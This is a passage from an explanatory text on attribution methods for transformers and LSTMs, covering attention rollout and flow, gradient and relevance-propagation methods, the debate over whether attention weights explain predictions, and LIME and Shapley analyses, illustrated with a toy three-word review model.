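The attention flow scores add up to more than 1 because the method calculates each input token's maximum flow separately, as if nothing flowed to the other. In deeper networks, paths share connections, so adding up the smallest capacity on each path would count some capacity twice. The method therefore needs a maximum-flow algorithm. For a text with *n* tokens and a model with *d* layers, its computing time grows with *d*²*n*⁴, compared with *dn*² for rollout. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the computing time by 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout.

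Flow spreads its scores over a set of important tokens, while rollout focuses more sharply. In the verb model, both matched the effect of blanking out single words much better than the last layer's raw weights did. Eggen and colleagues cite a proof that attention flows are Shapley values, though these values divide up the flow through the attention graph, not the model's output.

Rollout and flow use only attention weights, so their scores still have no sign and are the same for every label.

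### Multiplying the weights by the values

In the three-word review, the word with the largest attention weight, "film", has a value of zero. Multiplying each weight by the word's value gives

film: 0.5 × 0 = 0

dull: 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6

charming: 0.2 × 6 = +1.2

This restores the signs and puts "charming" first. The three products also add up to the model's output of 0.6.

In a real transformer the value is a vector with no obvious sign. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed using its length. Let α be the attention weight and *f*(*x*) the token's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. Each token's score is

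‖α*f*(*x*)‖

where the bars stand for the ordinary length of a vector. In BERT, the length of *f*(*x*) typically varied by about 22% around its average within a head, so the weights alone misstate what each token contributes.

The length is never negative, so for the review this method gives 0, 0.6 and 1.2 and loses the minus sign again. The method also describes a token's contribution to the output of only one attention step. Later layers may amplify or cancel that contribution, so one still has to combine the layers.

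Even the signed products don't account for the weight that "film" takes from the other words. "Film" gets a score of 0, although masking it raises the output from 0.6 to 1.

### Multiplying the weights by gradients

Grad-SHAP takes gradients with respect to the input numbers. One can also take them with respect to the attention weights, which connects each weight to the score for a chosen label. Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative gradients to zero and average the result over all layers and heads:

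score = mean over layers and heads of [α × max(0, gradient)]

In the three-word model, the gradient for each weight is the word's value, so the scores for the favourable label are 0, 0 and +1.2. "Dull" scores 0 for this label but 0.6 for the unfavourable one, so a user who wants to see the evidence on both sides has to run the method twice. "Film" gets zero for both labels because the gradient is computed as if each weight could change on its own, although the weights must sum to 1.

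Grad-SAM averages scores across layers without tracing how tokens mix. A large score in the last layer therefore goes to the word at that position, even if the vector there mostly carries information from other words.

Eggen and colleagues built a Shapley method from these scores. In one version, the value of a group of tokens is the sum of their entries in the classification token's row. Because the value is a sum, each token's Shapley value equals its own entry, so this version gives the same scores as Grad-SAM for that row.

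Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined gradients with rollout. They first pass the label's score backwards through the network to give every attention weight a relevance, by a procedure that the next part of this section explains. They then replace rollout's matrices with

*A* = *I* + mean over heads of max(0, gradient × relevance)

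and multiply the layers as before. The result depends on the label. In pictures that contain two objects, their method highlighted a different object for each label, while rollout produced the same picture for both.

Multiplying relevance by the gradient can give a word's score the wrong sign. In the three-word model, a weight's relevance is proportional to the weight times its gradient, so multiplying by the gradient again effectively squares it. The relevances are 0, −0.5 and 1, the gradients are 0, −2 and 6, and the products are 0, +1 and +6. "Dull" gets a positive score for the favourable label because two minus signs cancel. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point in general terms, describing the result as an approximation of a squared relevance. It also reports that Chefer and colleagues later dropped the relevance and multiplied the attention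 weight by its gradient, which improved faithfulness in some attention layers.

### Propagating relevance through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's output and divides it among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among its inputs, and so on back to the tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the principle behind it, which is that the shares in every layer should sum to the output. In a linear layer, each unit *j* adds up the contributions *xᵢwᵢⱼ* of its inputs to a total *zⱼ*, and the rule divides its relevance in the same proportions:

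relevance of input *i* = sum over *j* of (*xᵢwᵢⱼ* / *zⱼ*) × relevance of *j*

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

Attention needs another rule, because it multiplies weights by values and both depend on the input. CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues introduced in 2022, holds the attention weights fixed and passes all the relevance through the values. For the review, this gives scores of 0, −0.6 and +1.2, the same as attention times value.

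AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, sends half the relevance through the values and half through the weights. To get past the softmax, it uses the logits, the numbers that the softmax takes as input. With *z* for a word's logit, α for its weight and *R* for the relevance of that weight,

relevance of the logit = *z* × (*R* − α × sum of all *R*)

Half of this goes to the word's key and half to the query, which belongs to the classification token. In the three-word model, *z* is the natural logarithm of *g*, so the logits are 1.61 for "film", 1.10 for "dull" and 0.69 for "charming". The relevances of the weights are half of the products above: 0, −0.3 and +0.6, with a sum of 0.3. For "film", the logit gets

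1.61 × (0 − 0.5 × 0.3) = −0.24

and half of that, −0.12, reaches the word. The same steps give −0.51 for "dull" and +0.79 for "charming". "Film" now has a negative score, as it does in SHAP, because the calculation takes the competition for weight into account.

The three scores add up to only 0.15. The query receives −0.15, and the remaining 0.60 goes to a constant term in the softmax rule. Achtibat and colleagues defend this term by arguing that a softmax returns equal shares even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from any input.

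| Method | Computed from | film | dull | charming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weights, rollout or flow | attention only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Value-weighted length | attention and values | 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| CP-LRP | attention and values | 0 | −0.60 | +1.20 |
| Grad-SAM | attention and gradients | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Chefer and colleagues | relevance and gradients | 0 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| AttnLRP | attention, values and logits | −0.12 | −0.51 | +0.79 |

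The first three methods agree here because the model has a single layer. For rollout and flow, the table leaves out the classification token's own share and rescales the rest. Every method that goes beyond attention weights ranks "charming" first and "film" last by absolute score, while attention alone gives the reverse order.

LRP takes much less compute than KernelSHAP, which needs thousands of model runs. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes LRP as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which takes one backward pass through the network. LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, includes an example for LLaMA, Meta's family of language models.

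The drawback is that the scores depend on how a programmer arranged the calculation. You et al. show this with the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, AttnLRP's rule of halves gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one of the numbers to zero would reduce the product from 24 to 0.

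The three-word model has a similar problem. Dividing every *g* by 10, including the mask's, leaves all the attention weights and all eight outputs unchanged, but AttnLRP's score for "film" moves from −0.12 to +0.05. (This assumes the change comes from the words' own vectors, not from a bias term, which would absorb it.) So the negative score that looked like an advantage over CP-LRP is not reliable. You et al. also suspect the softmax rule. In BERT, CP-LRP's scores matched the effect of removing single words more closely than AttnLRP's did on one sentiment data set, and about equally well on another.

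Two methods from 2025 extend this approach. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier versions ignore positional encodings, the numbers that represent each token's position in a transformer's input. BERT adds a position vector to each word vector, so some of the relevance belongs to the position. Their method, PA-LRP, calculates that part separately and adds it to the token's score. But it includes only positive contributions in the final sum, so it can't show that a word counted against the label.

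*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software records for computing gradients. The paper calls its method model-agnostic, but in a different sense from LIME, since the method still needs access to the model's internal calculations.

### Weight on separators, punctuation and first tokens

In a real classifier, much of the attention goes to tokens other than content words. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and found remarkably large weights on the classification token, separators, commas and full stops. This is probably because a head's weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is useful to it. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that BERT's heads place this spare weight on the separator because it appears in every input.

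The lengths of the value vectors support that explanation. Separators with larger weights tended to have shorter transformed vectors (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary tokens there was almost no relationship (−0.06). A weight of 0.8 on the separator can therefore mean that the head did very little. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their attention weights were no smaller on average, so raw weights tend to overstate the contribution of words such as "the".

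Chefer and colleagues leave the special tokens out of the final row. It is better to average the heads before dropping these tokens. Suppose that one head gives the separator 0.9, "film" 0.09 and "dull" 0.01, and another gives the separator 0, "film" 0.2 and "dull" 0.8. Averaging the heads first and then dropping the separator gives "film" 26% of the remaining weight and "dull" 74%. Dropping the separator first and rescaling each head to sum to 1 gives "film" 55% and "dull" 45%, because the first head then counts as much as the second, even though it put only 10% of its weight on words. With rollout, the special tokens should stay in until all the layers have been multiplied, since they can carry information from words in earlier layers.

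Dropping special tokens does nothing about commas and full stops. Value-weighted lengths reduce those scores without a list of tokens to exclude.

Rollout can also inflate the scores of early tokens in generative models. Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so any weight that reaches the first token during rollout stays there. Suppose that every token in a three-token text spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it. For the last token, rollout gives scores of 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67 after one layer, but 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01 after twelve. The first token appears to dominate even though no head gave it more attention than the other available tokens.

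Abnar and Zuidema warn that both rollout and flow have this bias, and advise normalising for the number of tokens each position can see, but they give no formula. One option is to divide each token's rollout score by the score it would get under even attention, as in the example. This removes the built-in advantage, but the last token's divisor after twelve layers is below 0.01, so dividing by it magnifies small errors in the score.

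## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

People often use attention weights without correcting them for values or gradients. They colour each word of a text by its weight and read the darkest words as the reasons for the prediction. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether this is legitimate, and *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) lists 28 works on the question. Much of the debate concerns six tests, which users can also run on their own models.

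| Test | Result that supports reading weights as importance | Requires |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the weights with gradient or leave-one-out scores | The rankings are similar | The trained model |
| Shuffle or replace the weights | The output changes | The trained model |
| Set weights to zero, highest first | The decision changes after a few removals | The trained model |
| Freeze attention to equal weights | The model becomes less accurate | Retraining |
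| Train a second model to attend elsewhere | It can't reproduce the outputs | Retraining |
| Give the weights to a simpler model | The simpler model becomes more accurate | Training the simpler model |

### Agreement with other importance scores

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank words much as other importance measures do, and different weights should produce a different output. Their data covered seven binary classification tasks, question answering, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

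Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, so the vector it produces for each word also reflects the words before and after it. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. For comparison, they used a simpler averaging model in which each vector depends only on its own word.

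They compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is missing. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and a tau of 0.4 means that 70% of the pairs are in the same order. In the three-word review, masking "film", "dull" or "charming" changes the output by 0.4, 0.9 or 1.27 respectively. The attention weights rank the words in exactly the reverse order, so tau is −1.

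| Dataset | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Averaging model: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
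| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI (natural language inference) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The ranges cover the averages for the different predicted classes. In the LSTM, attention agreed only weakly with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. Those two measures agreed with each other considerably better on every dataset except SNLI.

The averaging model did better because each word can affect the output only through its own vector, so its attention weight is a direct factor in its effect. In an LSTM, "waste" also changes the vectors of the words around it and can influence the output through their weights. The weight is only one factor even in an averaging model such as the three-word model, whose tau is still −1.

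Kendall's tau may understate agreement in long texts, because most of the pairs it counts are pairs of unimportant words whose order is largely noise. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) calls the resulting correlations misleading and instead uses Pearson correlation, which gives large weights more influence. On the CNN questions, it found a Pearson correlation of 0.58 between an ordinary LSTM's attention and its gradients, compared with the tau of 0.20 in the table. The two measures have different scales and the studies trained separate models, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

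Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection and argued that noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, but that correlation was much higher than attention's correlation with either measure. They conceded that attention might still agree with these measures about the top few words, and that neither measure is the ground truth about the model. Some researchers have since rejected agreement between measures as a test of validity altogether.

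### Different weights, same output

To test whether different attention weights would change a prediction, Jain and Wallace varied only those weights, keeping the trained model and the word vectors fixed. They first shuffled the weights randomly 100 times. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01.

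"Attention is not Explanation" gives the example of a negative film review in which the model gave "waste" a high weight. A search for different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged found a set that emphasised "was" instead. The output was 0.01 (strongly negative) with either set. Shuffling the review's original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The paper reports many such cases in every dataset, including some where a single word had a very high weight.

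Changing the attention weights did change the output for discharge summaries that the model classified as showing diabetes, as one would hope if the weights explain the prediction. This is probably because a few words in such a summary are near-conclusive and the model has to attend to them.

The three-word review shows why alternative weights are so easy to find. Replacing the model's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with 0, 0.675 and 0.325 gives the same output:

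0.675 × (−2) + 0.325 × 6 = 0.6

The weights only have to sum to 1 and produce the right output. With three words, these two conditions leave one weight free to vary. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, which leaves 177 weights free.

### Removing the highest weights first

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) held attention to a lower standard, asking only whether the weights identify the vectors that matter most to the final attention layer, regardless of which words contributed to those vectors. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes.

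Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which is evidence for using attention as an explanation. But the difference was often tiny, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts. Serrano and Smith suggest this is partly because the evidence is spread over a document, so any one of several sentences is enough to classify it.

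They therefore removed items in order of weight, highest first, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, a few removals should be enough. In the three-word review, removing "film" raises the output to 1.2, and then removing "dull" raises it to 6, so the verdict is still favourable with only one word left. Ranking the words by gradient puts "charming" first, and removing it lowers the output to −0.75, which makes the verdict unfavourable.

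The same weakness was less pronounced in real models. For every model whose vectors included context, the number of texts on which the gradient ranking changed the prediction faster was at least 1.6 times the number on which the attention ranking did. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which is also the basis of Grad-SAM, often worked slightly better than using the gradient alone. Attention beat a random order in many cases, but Serrano and Smith concluded that it is only a noisy predictor of importance.

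The results depended heavily on how far each vector could draw on other words. In recurrent models that attend to individual words, the decision often stayed the same until much of the text was gone, whichever ranking was used. It changed sooner if each vector could draw only on nearby words, and soonest if each vector represented one word alone. In those simplest models, attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better. This fits the correlations in the averaging model and suggests the same cause, that information about a word spreads to other positions before attention is applied.

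### The reply: weights belong to a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights on two grounds.

Their first objection is that a model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. The same parameters have to work for every text, so the weights for one text can't be set freely. Suppose we change the parameters of the three-word model so that *g* is almost 0 for "film", 6.75 for "dull" and 3.25 for "charming". The full review still gets 0.6, but with "dull" masked, the output is about 4.6 instead of 1.5. Alternative weights that give the same output for one review may not belong to any model that makes the same predictions overall.

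Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides an explanation, not the only one. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "a waste", either may be enough for a negative verdict, and moving attention weight from one to the other would then leave the prediction unchanged. This wouldn't mean that the model had ignored the first word. Jain and Wallace accept that several explanations may be possible, but say that the model should then highlight all of them.

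This second objection defends only the claim that the highlighted word was part of what the model used. Most people draw a stronger conclusion from a heat map, that the highlighted words produced the prediction and the pale ones did not.

The first objection has less force against Serrano and Smith. They also altered weights in a trained model, but they did so to measure how much each item contributed and did not present the new weights as a rival explanation.

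### What retraining showed

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran the experiments they thought were needed, using the same kind of LSTM on the binary classification tasks. They trained one version with all attention weights fixed to be equal, and another to reproduce the original model's outputs with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms.

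| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights | Trained to attend elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – |

On the two news datasets, learned attention was barely better than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets from their later experiments, since a model that hardly needs attention can't be used to test whether attention explains predictions. The result is still useful to someone who has such a model, because it shows that the model's attention weights are not worth reading.

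The last column supports the critics. A retrained model, with one set of parameters for the whole dataset, could have quite different attention weights from the original and predict equally well. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights averaged 0.41 to 0.51, on a scale from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should concern anyone who treats attention as the one faithful explanation. They also showed that changing the weights separately for each text exaggerates the problem. In one IMDB review, that method moved all the weight to a single arbitrary word, while the retrained model still spread its weight over several.

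Attention weights vary to some extent even without an adversary. Eight models that differed only in their random starting values assigned very different weights on summaries without diabetes, though quite similar ones on the SST sentences. A user can repeat this check by training the same model several times, but different weights in two models don't prove that either explanation is false, because each set could be faithful to its own model.

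Their final test used the attention weights in a much simpler network that sees each word without its context. On IMDB, this network had an F1 score of 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights. The score fell to 0.700 with weights from an adversary, a model trained to attend elsewhere. The pattern was similar on SST, but on the anemia data the adversary's weights worked as well as the original LSTM's.

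Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter. Their result reasonably supports that conclusion about the task, but it is weaker evidence of how the LSTM reached a particular prediction. A model that attends to "was" may be using information about "waste" from that position, which a network that sees "was" in isolation can't recover. The adversary's weights would then fail as a guide for that network even if they correctly described the adversary's own computation.

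The answer also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reproduced the trained adversary on classification, but the procedure did not produce different attention for question answering or natural language inference. Vashishth and colleagues found in 2019 that random attention weights hardly affect text classification, whereas equal weights make a translation model much worse. Results from sentiment classifiers may therefore understate the importance of attention in other tasks.

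### Why not use a method built for the purpose?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the debate had overlooked the obvious question of why anyone would use attention to explain a prediction when other methods were designed for it. The goal in most of the papers was to tell a model developer which words mattered to a prediction. Gradients, relevance propagation and leave-one-out were designed for that, and they usually take into account the whole computation from the words to the output, while attention weights describe one step of it. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients instead of using the gradients themselves.

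They also rejected convenience as a defence, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. In translation, where researchers first used attention to show which source word matches which translated word, Ding and colleagues found in 2019 that these other methods identify the matches better. According to Bibal and colleagues, Thorne and colleagues found in the same year that LIME gave good explanations of an attention-based inference model where the attention weights did not.

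This argument holds even if every objection to the 2019 experiments is right, because it depends only on there being a better alternative. Bastings and Filippova admit that the alternatives also have faults. Removing words creates texts unlike the training data, some of the methods are unreliable, and a list of word scores is an explanation only in a very narrow sense. Their argument therefore counts against using attention by default, but it does not show that any particular alternative is reliable.

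They exempt research into what attention does inside a model. A weight is the exact number that a head uses to mix information, so by construction it correctly shows where the head took its information from. Clark and colleagues, for example, found heads in BERT that link verbs to their direct objects. Eggen and colleagues similarly argue that using the weights is justified when the goal is "architectural faithfulness", meaning an explanation built from the model's central mechanism, but they accept that the weights don't directly determine the output.

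### What carries over to transformers

The 2019 experiments mostly used recurrent networks with one attention head. In a transformer, information about the words reaches the classification token only through attention. The finding that a classifier hardly needs attention therefore doesn't transfer to transformers, and neither do the particular correlations.

The problem of information spreading between positions also occurs in transformers, and it gets worse with every layer. Transformers can also have alternative weights. One head in the smaller BERT outputs 64 numbers, so for a text of more than 65 tokens, different weights can give that head exactly the same output. Brunner and colleagues (2020) therefore split a transformer's attention weights into a part that affects the output and a part that does not. The reply about trained parameters applies here too, since the model may be unable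 to produce the alternative weights.

In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues trained models, including BERT, to give little attention to certain words while still relying on them. Low attention to a word therefore doesn't show that a model ignores it. This matters to an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden word, such as one that reveals an applicant's sex.

Recent studies of large language models instead test whether the amount of attention to a passage predicts what the model does. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word. In the condition where most failures occurred, attention to the forbidden word within the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. Attention to the words "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. The paper describes attention as a routing signal rather than a direct indicator of what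 information the model uses.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five versions of a text meant to change a model's behaviour. The version that received the most attention had no effect, and the only effective version ranked third in attention. The comparison covered 36 matched cases and one layer. Both studies averaged the weights over heads, which could hide a single head that matters. They show that an average of raw weights can fail as a predictor, but not that attention contains no useful information.

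In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to predict which words people would mark as the reasons for a label, using the attention weights from the 12 heads in BERT's last layer. Mihaila tested the network on three tasks, training it only on the other two each time. On all three, it matched human markings better than 13 other methods, including LIME, SHAP and rollout. On a grammar task, for example, its F1 score was 0.468, compared with 0.356 for the next best method.

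These results measure plausibility. Mihaila prefers that standard because tests of faithfulness have serious problems, but the network is trained directly for plausibility. If a classifier relied on "Posting" to recognise atheists, a network trained on human markings would learn not to highlight that word.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "explanation" means, as Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge. They argue that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of other explanations doesn't count against it, and people have to judge whether it is convincing. If an explanation has to identify the words on which the output depends, raw attention weights are weak evidence in both recurrent networks and transformers. Lopardo and colleagues note that both sides relied mainly on experiments, and they connect attention with LIME algebraically in a one-layer transformer.

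A user who has only a heat map can check it with a few extra runs of the model, masking a different one of the highest-weighted words each time. If the output barely changes, the heat map may not explain the prediction, but the same result could occur if several words repeat the same evidence. Masking those words together would distinguish the two cases.

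## Why the same prediction gets different explanations

Attention weights, gradients, LIME and SHAP would disagree even with ideal settings and no sampling error, because each computes a different quantity from the same model. For a small enough transformer, one can write these quantities down and compare them, as Lopardo and colleagues did for their one-layer sentiment classifier. They illustrated the disagreement with the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". Every method they tried gave "questionable" a high score, but the attention weights ranked "popular" first, and only LIME and one of the gradient methods marked "questionable" as negative.

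### Gradients and LIME in a one-layer transformer

The classifier averages several heads, each followed by a linear output layer. It has no residual connections, and its only non-linear step is the softmax. For one head, let α be a token's attention weight, *v* its value vector and *v̄* the attention-weighted average of all the value vectors. Let *q* be the classification token's query, *d* the number of entries in a key, *u* the output layer, and *W*ᵥ and *W*ₖ the matrices that produce values and keys. The first theorem gives the gradient of the output with respect to the token's input vector:

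gradient = α × *W*ᵥᵀ*u* + (α / √*d*) × [*u* · (*v* − *v̄*)] × *W*ₖᵀ*q*

Changing a token's vector affects the output in two ways. It changes the information the token passes on (the first term) and how much attention the token receives (the second term). The formula is exact and requires no assumptions beyond the architecture.

In the three-word review, the first term is proportional to the attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The second is proportional to α × (*v* − 0.6), where 0.6 is the average value. This gives −0.30 for "film", −0.78 for "dull" and +1.08 for "charming". Extra attention to "film" lowers the output because its value of zero is below the average.

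Because α multiplies both terms, attention weights and gradients are correlated to some extent in this model. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may not hold in deeper models. The gradient for each token is a vector, with 128 entries in their experiments, so users have to reduce it to one number per token. They can take its mean, its length or its dot product with the token's vector, and these choices can lead to different word rankings.

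The second theorem describes LIME, and it needs more assumptions:

- LIME uses many perturbations, a negligible penalty and a large kernel width, so all perturbations count about equally.
- Every word in the text is distinct and is a single token.
- The model reads a window of *N* tokens and fills the unused places with the mask token. The text has *N*^ε tokens, with ε between 0 and 1, so it takes up a shrinking share of the window as *N* grows.
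- The values stay below a fixed limit, and the unnormalised attention scores *g* stay between two positive limits.

For one head, the theorem then states

LIME score ≈ 3/2 × *u* · (α*v* − α′*v*′)

where *v*′ is the mask token's value and α′ is the weight it would get in the same position if the whole text were masked. With several heads, the score is the average over them. The proof gives an error of order *N*^(−3/2) or *N*^(ε−2), whichever is larger. (The exponent appears without its minus sign in the theorem's own statement, apparently a misprint.)

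An attention weight is only the α in the product *u* · α*v*. It leaves out the value *v* and the output layer *u*, and therefore the sign of the token's contribution. If the output layer cancels a token's value, LIME's score no longer depends on how much attention the token received, which Lopardo and colleagues count as an advantage of LIME.

| Quantity | film | dull | charming |
|---|---|---|---|
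| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gradient, second term | −0.30 | −0.78 | +1.08 |
| Attention × value | 0 | −0.60 | +1.20 |
| The theorem's LIME formula | 0 | −0.90 | +1.80 |
| LIME, equal weights | −0.19 | −1.04 | +2.14 |

The formula ranks the words correctly but gives "film" a score of 0 instead of −0.19. The missing −0.19 comes from the attention weight that "film" takes from the other words. The proof leaves out such effects because one word hardly changes the total of all the *g* values in a long window. The review has only three words and no padding, so one word changes the total a lot.

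The factor of 3/2 appears to be a mistake. Suppose we put the review in a window of 1,000 tokens, with 997 padding tokens that have the mask's *g* of 1 and value of 0. The total of the *g* values is almost constant, so the output is nearly a sum of fixed amounts, one for each word present. Linear regression recovers such amounts exactly. LIME's scores are −0.006 for "dull" and +0.012 for "charming", which equal attention times value. The theorem gives −0.009 and +0.018. The proof goes wrong when it averages over the number of words removed. It treats every number as equally likely even given that a particular word survived, but a word is more likely to survive when LIME removes few words.

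In the original review, LIME's scores for "dull" and "charming" are about 1.75 times the product of attention and value for a different reason. The masks receive less attention than the words they replace, so the remaining words count for more. The same effect in real reviews may explain why the formula did well in experiments. Over the full test set of film reviews, the average distance between the formula's list of scores and LIME's was 0.81, or roughly 0.1 per word for a review with 71 distinct words.

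Lopardo and colleagues could not extend the formula to deeper models, where approximation errors may build up from layer to layer. They did compare LIME with the first layer's average attention in a six-layer classifier, but on only one negative review, which is too little to generalise from. The correlation was −0.42, but +0.67 when they ignored the signs of LIME's scores. Attention weights were therefore high for many of the words LIME scored as important, but did not show whether those words pushed the model toward a positive or negative classification.

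### Which quantity a Shapley value divides

SHAP divides the model's output among the words. The Shapley formula can divide any other quantity too, so two methods can both produce Shapley values and still disagree. The values depend on the game, which consists of a set of players and a payoff for each group of players.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention weights are not the Shapley values of any game unless every token receives equal attention. Shapley values add up to the total payoff, so the total payoff would have to be the total attention. The weights given out by each token that attends to others sum to 1, so that token adds exactly 1 to the payoff of any group it joins, and its Shapley value is 1. But some tokens receive more attention than others, so their attention can't all equal 1. An input token that receives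 attention and gives out none would have a Shapley value of 0, which doesn't match the attention it receives either.

This argument assumes that a group's payoff is the attention its members give out. If the payoff is instead the attention they receive from the classification token, each member adds its own weight regardless of the other members, and that weight is its Shapley value. Eggen and colleagues' first version, which gives the same scores as Grad-SAM, uses a game of this kind. One can turn any list of numbers into Shapley values this way, so the label "Shapley value" means little unless one knows the payoff.

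Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claimed that it produces Shapley values if the players are all tokens in one layer and the payoff is the total flow through the group. Their proof assumes that blocking one token never affects the flow through another in the same layer. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) showed that this assumption is false. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to the same third token, which can pass on only 0.5. Together they deliver 0.5, not 1, so what one adds depends on whether the other is already there. Shapley values would split the 0.5 equally because the two tokens are identical, but a single maximum-flow calculation could assign all of it to either one.

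Metzger and colleagues repaired the result by computing the maximum flow separately for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each token's flow is then its Shapley value, but they call this correspondence trivial. In the example, each token gets 0.5, and the two scores add up to twice the network's maximum flow.

Under either definition, the payoff differs from the model's output. Reversing the sign of every value in the three-word model changes its output from 0.6 to −0.6 but doesn't change any flow. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their payoff reflects the model's confidence, not whether its prediction is correct. Even the link with confidence is loose, since doubling every value would double the output without changing the flows.

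The guarantees that make Shapley values attractive also apply only to the chosen payoff. One guarantee is that a player who never changes the payoff gets a score of 0. If "film" had a *g* of 1, masking it would never change the output because it would be indistinguishable from the mask. SHAP would therefore give it a score of 0, but its attention weight and its flow would both be 1/6. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, which divides a payoff built from attention and gradients. Its scores are faithful to that payoff, and they describe the model only to the extent that the payoff does.

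Leave-one-out scores do use the model's output, but they measure only the effect of removing each word from the complete text. In the review they are −0.40, −0.90 and +1.27, which add up to −0.03 instead of 0.6. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of two parts of a network that play the same critical role when only one is needed. Removing either alone changes nothing, so both get a leave-one-out score of 0, while their Shapley values are equal and above zero.

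### Why one score per token is a poor fit for transformers

People tend to read attribution scores as a sum. If a word has a score of 2, they expect removing it to lower the output by 2. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can't behave this way across texts of different lengths, except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

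The proof uses texts that repeat a single token. In an additive model, each further "charming" would add the same amount. A transformer takes a weighted average of the value vectors, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. The three-word model outputs 12/2 = 6 for "charming" and 24/4 = 6 for "charming charming". An additive model that starts at 0 and outputs 6 for "charming" would output 12 for "charming charming".

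The proof leaves out positional encodings, and Leemann and colleagues rely on experiments to argue that the conclusion still holds when they are included. In their film-review example, BERT's score for two texts joined together is not the sum of its scores for the separate texts, while the scores from a simple word-counting model do add up.

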